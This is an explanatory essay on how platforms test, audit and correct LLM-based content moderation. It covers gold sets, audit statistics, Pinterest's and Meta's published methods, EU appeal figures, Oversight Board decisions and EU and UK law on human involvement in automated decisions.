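*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest builds its gold sets. Staff publish each set as a fixed version and tie its labels to one version of the policy. When they add cases, they use software to look for cases unlike any already in the set, so that the experts spend their limited time on new kinds of material.

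This method deliberately gives rare and difficult cases a larger share of the gold set than they have on the platform. The gold set can therefore badly misstate the everyday error rate, though it is still useful for comparing two prompts. Suppose quoted threats make up a quarter of the gold set but only 1% of real cases. An LLM that gets all of them wrong and everything else right would be 75% accurate on the gold set and 99% accurate on the platform.

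When Pinterest changes a policy, its experts relabel the existing gold set under the new rules before anyone changes a prompt. Comparing the old and new labels shows which kinds of content the change affects. Staff then test people and LLMs against only the new labels.

Tian and colleagues also measure how often labellers agree with each other, using Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance. If two labellers each call 90% of posts harmless, they would agree on 82% of posts by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they agree on 95%, kappa is (0.95 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement. A low kappa suggests that the rule is unclear. A high kappa with many errors against the gold set suggests that labellers misunderstand the rule in the same way, which a majority vote can't fix.

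Experts also disagree with each other. Kath and colleagues cite a study of implicitly toxic statements in which human annotators reached only moderate agreement. Suppose five experts split three to two on whether the teacher's comment counts as condemning the threat. A gold label of "no violation" doesn't record that split, and an LLM that agrees with the minority is counted as fully wrong. Deleting such cases would make the test easier and the score misleadingly high. It is better to keep the experts' votes, report results separately for agreed and disputed cases, and ask the people who write the rules to settle recurring disputes.

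Staff can also bias a gold set by correcting it selectively. Suppose the experts mislabelled 40 of 1,000 cases, and the LLM was right about 25 of them but made the same mistake on the other 15. If the experts recheck only the cases where the LLM disagrees with them, they will correct 25 labels in its favour and still count its 15 errors as correct answers. They also need to recheck a random sample of the cases where the LLM agrees with them.

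### Testing each step and then the whole

Staff can test summaries by comparing them with the experts' list of facts and counting missing facts and unsupported claims. They can then test the LLM's choice of policy area twice, first with summaries written by experts and then with its own. If accuracy falls from 95% to 90%, faulty summaries are lowering it by five percentage points. Staff can test suggested actions the same way, first giving the LLM the correct policy area and then the one it chose.

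An end-to-end test gives the LLM the original case file and checks only the final action. It measures what users will experience, including the effect of errors that pass from one step to the next. But it can miss a faulty step, because the LLM can reach the right action for the wrong reason.

Suppose a platform punishes both personal insults and harassment with removal and one strike. In a test of 1,000 cases, the LLM classifies 120 insults as harassment, and the end-to-end test counts all 120 as correct because the suggested penalty is the same. The platform then raises the penalty for harassment to a suspension. The LLM hasn't changed, but it now suggests 120 wrongful suspensions for every 1,000 cases. A separate test of the policy area would have revealed the fault before it caused harm.

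### A silent trial and a small release

In the next check, the LLM receives live cases and the platform records its recommendations without carrying them out. Reviewers decide the cases as before, without seeing the recommendations. Google's 30-day trial on 2,700 reported items worked this way. Live cases include incomplete files, unexpected languages and a realistic share of harmless posts, so this check can expose wrongful flags that were rare in a gold set.

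Reviewers' rulings are a convenient comparison for the LLM's output, but they can be wrong. Experts should decide a sample of the cases where the LLM and the reviewer disagree, and some where they agree, since both may be wrong.

Reviewers don't see the recommendations in a silent trial, so the platform needs a small release to learn how they will behave when they do. It randomly assigns perhaps 1% of accounts to the new system and leaves the rest on the old one. Both groups then go through the same news events and seasonal changes, whereas two successive months may differ in both. Assigning whole accounts instead of single cases also lets staff see whether a wrongful strike makes a user's later penalties heavier.

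The release should begin with actions the platform can undo, such as hiding a post. Staff should decide in advance what error rate will stop the release, because managers who have already paid for a new system may find reasons to accept a disappointing result.

A small release reveals little about rare harms. On the invented platform, 1% of accounts would produce about 1,000 cases a day. If the LLM wrongly closed an account in one case out of 10,000, that would happen once every ten days on average, so staff would learn almost nothing from a first week without one.

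### What a random audit can prove

After the full release, auditors keep checking random samples of closed cases. The samples need to include cases that the LLM closed without a reviewer and cases that ended in no action, or the auditors will never see the missed violations. They should also judge each case without seeing the recommendation or the ruling.

Suppose auditors check 400 cases and find 20 errors, which is 5%. Another sample of 400 would give a slightly different figure. For an error rate *p* and a sample of *n* cases, the usual 95% interval is approximately:

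*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If an audit finds 20 errors in 400 cases, the error rate is 5% with a margin of error of about two percentage points, so the interval runs from about 3% to 7%. If staff used this method on many samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases, so an audit of 1,600 cases with the same error rate would give an interval of about 4% to 6%.

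The formula fails when auditors find no errors, because it gives a margin of zero. Staff can instead estimate the highest error rate that could plausibly produce a sample with no errors. If the LLM errs in 1% of cases, the chance that 300 random cases contain no errors is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%, so the true error rate could still be about 1% after a perfect sample of that size. For samples of more than about 30 cases, dividing three by the number of cases approximates this limit.

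The limit is far higher for small groups. A language that makes up 2% of the platform's traffic supplies about eight of the 400 cases. If auditors find no errors in those eight, the true error rate could still be about 31%, since an LLM that errs that often would get all eight right about one time in 20. The platform could report an overall error rate of 5% while nearly a third of the rulings in that language were wrong.

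The remedy is to sample each group separately, for example by checking 400 cases in every major language, policy area or type of action. Staff then weight each group's error rate by its share of all cases to get the overall rate. If the error rate is 20% in a language with 2% of the traffic and 4% in the rest, the overall rate is 4.3%. A plain average of the two would wrongly give 12%.

Auditors need to read the errors as well as count them. Suppose a faulty prompt removes 1,000 posts like the teacher's in one day, or 1% of the day's 100,000 cases. An audit of 400 cases will contain about four of them. If audits usually find 20 errors, chance alone will move the count between about 12 and 28 on most days, so a total of 24 will look normal. An auditor who notices that four of the 24 errors involve users condemning a threat could find the fault that day.

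### Pinterest's daily measurements

Pinterest has one of the most detailed published systems for checking LLM judgements. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* how the company estimates every day what share of views goes to violating content. Pinterest uses the LLM labels only for this measurement, not to act against posts or users.

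A plain random sample would waste most of the labels, because violations are rare. Pinterest's software is more likely to select posts that have many views and that its older safety models rate as risky. It then reduces the weight of each post in proportion to its chance of selection, so a post that was ten times as likely to be picked counts a tenth as much. For three policy areas, the samples contained six to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone.

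Before Pinterest publishes a measurement for a new policy, it tests the LLM and its prompt on a gold set labelled by experts. It also compares the LLM's results with the majority vote of three human reviewers. The measurement goes live only if the LLM's bias and the quality of its decisions are within tolerances set for that policy. After that, people check a random part of each day's sample, and staff regularly retest the LLM on updated gold sets.

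Dobi and colleagues scored people and LLMs against the experts' labels in two policy areas. They keep the actual scores confidential and report only the difference from one trained, non-expert reviewer, in percentage points:

| Labeller | Recall, area A | False-positive rate, area A | Recall, area B | False-positive rate, area B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three reviewers | +3.3 | −1.9 | +2.8 | −1.3 |
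| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | −8.0 | −2.7 | −7.5 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 | +8.2 | +3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 | −4.1 | +2.1 |
| Majority of three LLM judgements | −5.0 | −2.7 | −0.4 | +0.6 |

Three reviewers who voted did better than one reviewer on both measures in both areas, but no single LLM did better than one reviewer on both measures in either area. The majority of three LLM judgements came close to one reviewer in area B, while in area A it wrongly flagged less and missed more. Dobi and colleagues conclude that the automated system performs "on par with human review", which is roughly true if human review means a single reviewer, but not if it means three who vote.

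In area A, recall for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 differed by 18 points. If Pinterest had switched from one to the other without retesting, its charts could have shown a large change in violations even though only the model had changed.

The wording of a prompt can also change how often a model makes each kind of error. Tian and colleagues tested GPT-5 with two prompts in an earlier study of adult content. With a prompt designed to avoid false positives, its false-positive rate was 0.5 percentage points lower than a single reviewer's, but its recall was 10.3 points lower. With a "balanced" prompt, its recall was 13.5 points higher than the reviewer's and its false-positive rate was 16.5 points higher.

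The same test shows why a single score is a poor basis for deciding whether to launch a model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 was only half a point below the reviewer's, but its false-positive rate was 47.7 points higher. F1 does not count the harmless posts a model correctly leaves alone. Violations also made up about half of the gold set, so the wrongful flags lowered precision far less than they would on a real platform.

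Even tiny false-positive rates distort measurements of rare violations. If 0.1% of views go to violating content, an LLM with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1% will report about 0.19%, nearly double the truth. If staff know both rates, they can correct the result with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published for medical screening in 1978:

true share = (measured share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

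It is hard to confirm that an LLM wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of harmless posts, because people would need to check about 3,000 of them without finding a mistake. Pinterest normally publishes the share it measures without correcting for the LLM's errors. It corrects the figure when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of that share, or when the LLM's bias approaches the smallest change the system can detect.

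Pinterest runs two further tests to find out why an LLM's accuracy has changed. In the first, staff rerun the same model and prompt on an old version of the gold set. Since neither the cases nor the settings have changed, a different score points to a software bug, an unannounced change in something the system depends on, or randomness in the model's output. In the second, they test the LLM on the newest cases in the gold set. If accuracy falls only there, users are probably posting something that the prompt doesn't cover.

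### Correcting an LLM auditor with a small human sample

An LLM can audit far more cases than experts can, but it may overcount errors because it is too strict, or undercount them because it makes the same mistakes as the model it is checking. People can check each weak point or sign of bias that an LLM reports, but an error rate based only on its judgement is much harder to trust.

A small random sample graded by both experts and the LLM can correct the larger count. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed the general method, and *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) includes its simplest form:

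corrected rate = LLM's rate on the large sample + (experts' rate − LLM's rate) on the small sample

Suppose an LLM auditor grades 10,000 closed cases and reports errors in 600, or 6%. On another 400 random cases, the experts find 20 errors and the LLM reports 22. The LLM overcounted by two in 400, or half a percentage point, so the corrected rate is 5.5%.

The LLM helps more the less often it disagrees with the experts on individual cases. If they disagree on six of the 400, the 95% interval is about 4.2% to 6.8%. Experts working alone would need to grade more than 1,000 cases to get an interval that narrow. If they disagree on 16, the margin is about two percentage points either way, which is hardly better than the experts' 400 cases would give without the LLM.

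The method does not assume that the LLM is accurate, but if the LLM grades poorly, the simple version could be less precise than the experts' sample alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a refinement that multiplies the LLM's grades by an adjustable weight. A suitable weight keeps the corrected estimate at least as precise as one from human labels alone, and the estimate remains unbiased even if the LLM is biased.

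Both samples must come from the same mix of cases, so a gold set full of difficult posts can't serve as the small sample. The experts must also grade without seeing the LLM's answers. If the experts share a misunderstanding of the rule, the corrected rate will reflect it. A correction that works for the platform as a whole may be wrong for a particular language, so each important group needs its own human-graded sample.

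### Limiting the damage from a fault

Quality assurance takes time, so a system with a faulty prompt can remove thousands of posts before the next audit. Platforms can set limits that slow or stop automatic actions when something looks wrong.

Suppose the invented platform normally removes 2,000 posts a day under its rule on threats, or about 83 an hour. A faulty prompt edit causes it to remove another 1,000 posts a day that quote a threat to condemn it, which adds about 42 an hour. If removals varied randomly around the usual level, most hours would have between 65 and 101 removals, so a count of 125 should set off an alarm. Real traffic rises and falls with the time of day and the news, so staff should compare each hour with the same hour in previous weeks. They also need alarms for sudden drops, which could mean the LLM has started to clear real threats.

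An alarm on the platform's total removals won't detect a fault that affects only a language few users write in. If removals in that language rise from five a day to 25, the total barely changes, so each language needs its own alarm.

Delaying enforcement gives staff time to respond to a fault. Suppose they need three hours to confirm the fault and stop the removals. About 125 innocent users will lose their posts if the platform removes posts immediately, but none will if it waits three hours before each removal. The delay also leaves real threats visible for three hours longer, so it suits insults or spam better than threats or child exploitation.

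A cap limits how many similar actions the software can take without a person. With a cap of 100 removals an hour under the threats rule, about 25 cases an hour would go to reviewers because of the faulty prompt. About eight of those would be posts like the teacher's, enough for an attentive reviewer to notice a pattern. Cases above the cap should go to a person instead of closing without action, because otherwise an attacker could reach the cap with junk posts and then post freely.

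Once staff find a fault, they can roll back to the previous prompt and model only if they have kept both. Dobi and colleagues use fixed model versions where possible, but if a platform rents its model, the developer may have withdrawn the old version.

Rollback stops new errors but does not repair old ones, so staff have to search for past cases the fault affected. A record of the prompt and model version narrows the search, but staff also need a copy of what the LLM received, since users may have edited or deleted the original posts. If the fault could have caused missed violations, the search has to include cases that closed without action. Staff can test the search by checking 300 removals it did not select. If all 300 were correct, up to about 1% of the unselected removals could still be wrong.

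Two events from October 2026 show how much timing matters. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) reports that Meta wrongly suspended the No Kings coalition's Instagram account, which disappeared for about 90 minutes at the height of the coalition's day of protests. Its administrators couldn't use it for several hours. Nothing in Meta's explanation suggests that an LLM moderating posts was involved. That month, during Brazil's presidential election, Meta told the country's electoral court that people would review any automatic restriction on the candidates' advertising accounts within two hours.

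That promise is better than an open-ended wait, but a review two hours after the restriction would have come too late for an account that was missing for 90 minutes. When an account's next few hours matter that much, a person needs to review the case before the restriction takes effect.

### What outsiders can check at Meta

Meta said in March 2026 that it tests every AI model in several phases before the model makes real enforcement decisions. The company compares each model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and requires the model to meet accuracy benchmarks. After release, Meta continuously tracks the model's accuracy and watches for unexpected changes.

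These are the right kinds of checks, and the most experienced reviewers are a stricter standard than average ones. But the announcement does not give the benchmarks, the size of the tests, or how large a fall in accuracy would make Meta withdraw a model.

Meta claims that its LLMs make 13% fewer errors than people, but detecting such a difference can require a large test. If people err in 5% of cases, 13% fewer errors would mean a rate of 4.35%. A test with separate cases for people and LLMs would need about 16,500 cases on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Meta could easily run a test of that size, but outsiders can't tell whether it did.

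Meta's published precision figures give outsiders a partial check. The company says people label samples in several languages and it expresses the uncertainty as a 95% range. But its overview of the first half of 2026 gives only rounded averages, about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram. If each average came from a sample of 1,000 removals, the margin of error would be almost two points either way, and the difference between the platforms could be due to chance.

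According to Wallace, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, an independent research organisation, also found in October 2026 that platforms had disclosed little about how their automated systems work or how they test them. It called relying on these systems as the main form of oversight during an election "an untested proposition". In *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case*, the Oversight Board asks platforms that close an account to tell its owner what part automation played in the review, which would at least help to separate LLM errors from others.

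Courts can demand more of platforms than researchers can. During the Brazilian election, President Lula's campaign accused Meta of restricting his posts. It also complained that Meta's automatic translation had favoured his opponent, Flávio, by turning "Flávio, future prisoner" into "Flávio future president". Meta blamed technical errors and denied treating the candidates unequally. The electoral court ordered Meta to prove that it had not restricted either candidate. Prosecutors then argued that the errors varied by candidate, which weakened Meta's explanation, and that Meta had not fully explained how its AI tool treated content about each candidate. Flávio's campaign later also complained of unfair treatment.

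Separate random samples of rulings on each candidate's posts would help settle such a dispute. An independent auditor could label 400 cases per candidate without seeing Meta's decisions, then estimate each error rate to within about two percentage points if the rates were near 5%. Meta would have to hand over the case files and its rulings, but it could keep its prompts and models secret.

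## Notices, appeals and the legal duty to involve people

An audit finds the teacher's case only if the random sample includes it. The teacher already knows that the platform made a mistake, and she can explain in one sentence that she was quoting somebody else's threat. Her appeal gives the platform this information without an audit, as long as she knows what she is accused of and somebody reads her reply.

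### What a useful notice contains

To contest a decision, a user needs to know which rule the platform applied, to what content, with what penalty and with how much automation. The appeal also has to reach someone who can reverse the decision. The invented platform could write to the teacher in either of these ways:

| | Hard to contest | Possible to contest |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | "Our community guidelines" | "Threats: statements that someone will physically harm a person" |
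| Content | No post identified | Her whole post, with the words at issue marked |
| Action | "We have restricted your account" | Post removed, one strike for a year, a warning |
| Automation | Not mentioned | An LLM chose the rule and a reviewer approved the penalty |
| Appeal | A button | A deadline, space for her explanation, and a reviewer who can restore the post and cancel the strike |

If a notice doesn't name the rule a user is accused of breaking, she may defend herself against the wrong accusation. If her appeal succeeds, cancelling the strike matters as much as restoring the post, because otherwise her next penalty will still be heavier.

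Some real notices resemble the middle column. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), a blog post relaying reports by The Canadian Press and CBC News, describes a Toronto woman whose Facebook and Instagram accounts Meta closed in September 2026. Meta told her only that her Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules". A college student accused of child exploitation told WMAR-2 News that Meta had refused to explain for "privacy and security reasons".

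Platforms have a reason to withhold some details. A scammer who learns that sending 50 messages an hour triggered a ban can avoid another ban by sending 49. But a platform can keep its detection methods secret and still name the rule and identify the post. If the post contains illegal images, the notice can give its date and a description.

An LLM can write detailed notices cheaply, but a notice based on a faulty summary will contain the same error. If the teacher reads in her notice that she "threatened a colleague", she at least knows which error to correct.

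### How an appeal repeats the mistake

Suppose the teacher appeals and the platform sends the original summary back to the same LLM. The summary still omits her condemnation, so the LLM will probably classify the post as a threat again. A different LLM, or a human reviewer who saw only the summary, would lack the same fact. The human reviewer would also see the earlier ruling on the screen, which would add a reason to agree with it.

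A new reviewer therefore helps little without new information. The appeal should include the original post, the nearby thread and the teacher's explanation. With that material, even the original LLM might get the case right. The new reviewer should not see the first ruling until they have reached their own.

Whoever decides the case should still check any explanation against the post, because the man who threatened the teacher's colleague could claim he was quoting a film.

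The Oversight Board makes the same point about account closures. It considers an appeal ineffective if the company runs "the same decision through the same automated process" with the same inputs. It wants users to be able to explain their appeals in writing, and suggests labels such as "it's news reporting" that link an appeal to an exception in the rules. In the teacher's case, a label for posts that quote a threat to condemn it would have pointed to the right exception.

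### What an overturn rate measures

The overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that the platform reverses. It is one of the few error measures that platforms publish regularly, but it can differ greatly from the share of all decisions that were wrong.

Suppose the invented platform removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them wrongly. If 30% of the users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, and 5% of the others do, the platform receives 300 justified appeals and 450 unjustified ones.

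| | Careful appeals | Appeals that repeat half the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals received | 750 | 750 |
| Decisions reversed | 300 | 150 |
| Overturn rate | 40% | 20% |
| Wrongful removals left in place | 700 | 850 |

The true error rate is 10% in both columns. The platform with worse appeals has the lower overturn rate and could present that rate as evidence of better moderation.

Many people never appeal, because they don't know they can, expect to lose or don't think one post is worth the trouble. Others can't appeal, for instance because they have lost access to the account they would need to use. Missed violations are even less visible. Someone who reported a threat may be able to challenge the platform's decision to leave it up, but if nobody reported it, there is no decision to challenge.

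Overturn rates are more useful as an alarm. If a faulty prompt removes 1,000 posts that quote threats, and 30% of the users appeal, careful reviewers will reverse 300 removals under one rule within days. Staff who read those appeals will quickly find the common cause. If the faulty prompt also decides the appeals, it will reject all 300 and the overturn rate will not rise.

### How often appeals succeed in the EU

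The largest public counts of appeals come from the European Union, whose Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users the right to complain to the platform and then to an independent dispute body. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users had appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and platforms reversed 30% of them.

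Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, compiled the very large platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. Platforms that disclosed outcomes decided 45.3 million complaints and fully or partly reversed 17.7 million decisions, or 39.1%. The rates varied enormously:

| Service | Complaints | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
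| SHEIN | 515,000 | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 427,000 | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 131,000 | 11.8% |

These figures don't show that YouTube moderates more accurately than TikTok. YouTube may receive weaker complaints, or reject more good ones. YouTube suspended users about 1.5 million times for making "manifestly unfounded" complaints, which fits either explanation. Sellers on shopping sites may win complaints by supplying a missing document, in which case the original decision could have been reasonable. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints and disclosed no outcomes. None of the rates separates LLM decisions from those of people or older classifiers.

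Very few users take their dispute to an outside body. Maynard counts 14,989 such disputes in the same six months, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. The outside bodies reached 7,770 decisions, and 6,641 of them (85.5%) went against the platform.

The largest complication with these figures is that the body may rule for the user by default if a platform doesn't supply the material in an eligible dispute. Often, therefore, nobody has judged the content, although Maynard interprets the figures as users winning before an independent judge. Appeals Centre Europe makes many such default rulings, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026), and platforms are "unable or unwilling" to provide the content in the vast majority of account-suspension disputes. In Austria, platforms supplied the content in only 13 of 102 eligible disputes, according to Krone's *Social-Media-Dienste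 sorgen für immer mehr Dispute*.

Where Appeals Centre Europe could examine the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. If other bodies disagreed equally often, and platforms counted every default as a loss, defaults in about 65% of cases would produce Maynard's 85.5%. The Commission reported a lower figure for the first half of 2025, when outside bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned 52% of the decisions in closed cases.

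The 59% doesn't describe ordinary moderation either. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, of which just over half were eligible. Three campaign groups sent in large batches of complaints about racist, antisemitic and xenophobic posts, Courthouse News reports. The centre reviewed 1,400 cases where platforms had left up posts reported as hate speech and overturned 70% of those decisions, according to Euronews (2026). That is good evidence that platforms missed violations among those 1,400 posts, but organisations that choose which posts to dispute will pick clear ones.

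Funding could also influence the out-of-court dispute system. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) point out in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* that all eleven certified bodies are currently free for users, while platforms pay the fees regardless of who wins. They argue that this rewards bodies for handling more disputes rather than for deciding them well, and call for empirical study. A body that depends on case fees also benefits from a reputation for siding with users, although that doesn't prove bias in any ruling.

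Platforms don't have to obey the rulings. Hughes (2026) says in *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that platforms have implemented many of Appeals Centre Europe's decisions, but he runs the centre and gives no count. The *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, an outside study that the European Commission published in November 2026, found the system "operational and developing". It lists five areas with problems, including the exchange of case information, fees and whether platforms implement the rulings.

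### The Oversight Board's account-closure decision

On 4 June 2026 the Oversight Board upheld Meta's closure of the Instagram account that had posted a bullseye over a journalist's face. The case was a pilot and the Board's first decision on a permanent account closure. Meta itself referred the case and the account holder made no submission, so the ruling did not test how well Meta's appeals work.

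The Board agreed with the closure because the threats were severe, but wrote that its decision was not "a blanket endorsement" of how Meta bans accounts. It found that Meta's slow response had left the journalist exposed to the threats and given the account holder fewer chances to learn what he was doing wrong and stop. It was also concerned that Meta had no clear framework for closing accounts over a single grave violation. Reviewers weigh factors such as "user behavior and recent activity", which two people could easily apply differently, and an LLM given the same instruction would have no firmer basis for its recommendation.

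The Board set out principles for platforms in general. Besides effective appeals, they include:

- publishing the penalty thresholds and the factors that reviewers consider
- telling users which rule they broke, and whether a government request or automation played a part
- keeping the reasons and the appeal available after an account closes
- counting closures for a single violation separately from those for accumulated strikes, with figures by region and language

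News outlets, including WMAR-2 News, called the Oversight Board's guiding principles recommendations, but the Board stated in its decision that it was making no formal recommendations because the case was a pilot. WMAR-2 News reported that Meta had not yet formally responded and had 60 days to say whether it would implement the Board's proposals. That process applies to recommendations, so it may not oblige Meta to respond to the guiding principles. Meta had promised in January, on its page about the case, to implement the decision, but it had nothing to reverse because the Board upheld the closure.

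The Oversight Board announced a second account case, which could produce formal recommendations, on 2 December in *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026). The case concerns an Instagram account whose profile picture showed leaders of the Iron Guard, a Romanian fascist movement, and whose name contained a racial slur. Two users reported the account, and a human reviewer found that the picture broke Meta's rules. Meta then removed the picture, added a severe strike and closed the account. The announcement doesn't make clear whether the reviewer chose to close the account or the closure followed automatically from the finding. The account holder did not appeal.

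### Do people decide appeals against closures?

In March 2026 Meta said that people would continue to handle decisions such as "making the final decision on appeals of account disablement". But many people who commented on the Board's first case believed that software had closed their accounts and rejected their appeals without human oversight, and some said the rejections came within moments.

The Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2026) shows that comments closed on 3 February, before Meta's statement. But Meta presented human decisions as existing practice, so the dates don't resolve the conflict. The Toronto woman appealed later, in September, and learned within minutes that her case was closed and that she could not appeal again.

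A fast rejection suggests automation but doesn't prove it. A reviewer with 72 seconds per case could reject an appeal within minutes. Software might reject some appeals as ineligible before they reach the stage that Meta calls the final decision. Or a person might approve an LLM's recommendation to reject the appeal. Meta's statement would then be literally true, but the user's suspicion would be largely right. The Board calls the commenters' accounts anecdotal.

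Meta could settle much of this by publishing how many appeals against account closures a human reviewer opened, what the reviewer saw and how long they spent on each. Outside dispute bodies can't settle it while platforms withhold the content from them in most suspension disputes.

The EFF, a digital rights group, thinks human moderators should decide all appeals. The Oversight Board would use AI for more thorough reviews and prioritise human review in edge cases, especially account closures for a single violation. The EU figures suggest a limit on the cost of the EFF's approach, which is the obvious objection to it. If each complaint took three minutes, the 45.3 million in Maynard's data would require about 1,540 eight-hour shifts a day across all the platforms that reported outcomes. Having people review only complaints about account closures would require far fewer shifts.

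### What EU and UK law require

Four articles of the DSA cover most of the path from decision to appeal:

| Article | What platforms must do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Report at least yearly on moderation, with indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools | Which measure of accuracy to use |
| 17 | Give the user the action, the facts, the legal or contractual ground, any use of automation and the ways to contest | Whether the automation was an LLM or an older classifier |
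| 20 | Accept free complaints for at least six months, and decide them under qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means" | How much a person must do in each case |
| 21 | Engage in good faith with a certified dispute body | Whether to follow its ruling |

The gap in Article 15 matters because a platform can choose a denominator that makes its error rate look low, as Meta did when it reported wrongful removals as a share of all content. Article 42 requires very large platforms to break down their accuracy indicators by official EU language, which could reveal a fault that an overall average hides. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), about 10% of the EU population uses each of these platforms every month, and the Commission added Reddit and Roblox to the group in August 2026.

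Article 21, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, also gives rights to users who submit notices reporting content. The teacher's colleague could therefore take a platform to a dispute body for leaving a threat up.

The DSA does not require a person to make the first decision. An LLM can remove the teacher's post by itself if the platform sends her a proper notice and doesn't leave her complaint to software alone. In October 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram did not let users support their appeals with explanations or evidence. This is not a finding that Meta broke the law. RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026) explains that breaches can bring fines of up to 6% of global revenue.

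Britain's proposals focus on making it easier to complain. In July 2026 the regulator Ofcom consulted on extra duties for the largest services under the Online Safety Act. According to a summary by the law firm Wiggin (2026), platforms would need complaint systems that are easy to find and use, and a faster procedure for journalistic content. They would also have to review successful appeals about content of democratic importance for signs that they were applying a policy inconsistently. This review could reveal a recurring LLM error that ruling on each appeal separately would miss. The consultation closed on 2 October, and the duties were still only proposals.

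### When approval counts as human involvement

Suppose an LLM recommends closing a seller's account and a reviewer clicks "approve". Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Closing an account that provides someone's income could well have such an effect, though removing a single post often may not. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. Where a platform relies on a contract or consent, the user can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

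In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording the article so that a contract could justify an automated decision even if a person could have made it. Anyone planning to rely on that exception therefore needs to check the wording in force.

If the reviewer's approval counts as real involvement, Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities finalised in 2018 require more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. A reviewer who sees only an LLM's summary and has to clear 400 cases a day would struggle to meet that standard. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal treated Uber's closure of several drivers' accounts as automated decisions, because Uber had not shown that its staff played more than a symbolic part.

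The EU's Court of Justice also extended Article 22 in December 2023, in case C-634/21. A lender had refused a woman credit after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise the agency could have avoided Article 22 by leaving the credit decision to the lender.

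The ruling could apply to an outside company that sells platforms risk scores for accounts. It applies less clearly when a platform's own LLM advises its own reviewer, because one company is then responsible for both the recommendation and the decision, which leaves less of a legal gap to close. It is also unsettled how strongly a reviewer must rely on a recommendation before it becomes the decision. A high approval rate doesn't settle this, since even careful reviewers would approve most of an accurate model's recommendations.

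Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision results from profiling. The act generally permits significant automated decisions, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data, such as information about religion or health. The organisation must tell people about such decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Because the test concerns human involvement in taking the decision, having a person review an appeal later doesn't make the original decision a human one. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

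None of these laws sets a minimum review time or requires reviewers to disagree with a certain share of recommendations. A platform that wants evidence that its reviewers influence decisions could place 100 deliberately wrong recommendations in the review queue, without carrying any of them out, and count how many the reviewers reject. Rejecting 80 would be clear evidence of influence, but if they rejected only five, the platform would find it hard to argue that people are deciding its cases.
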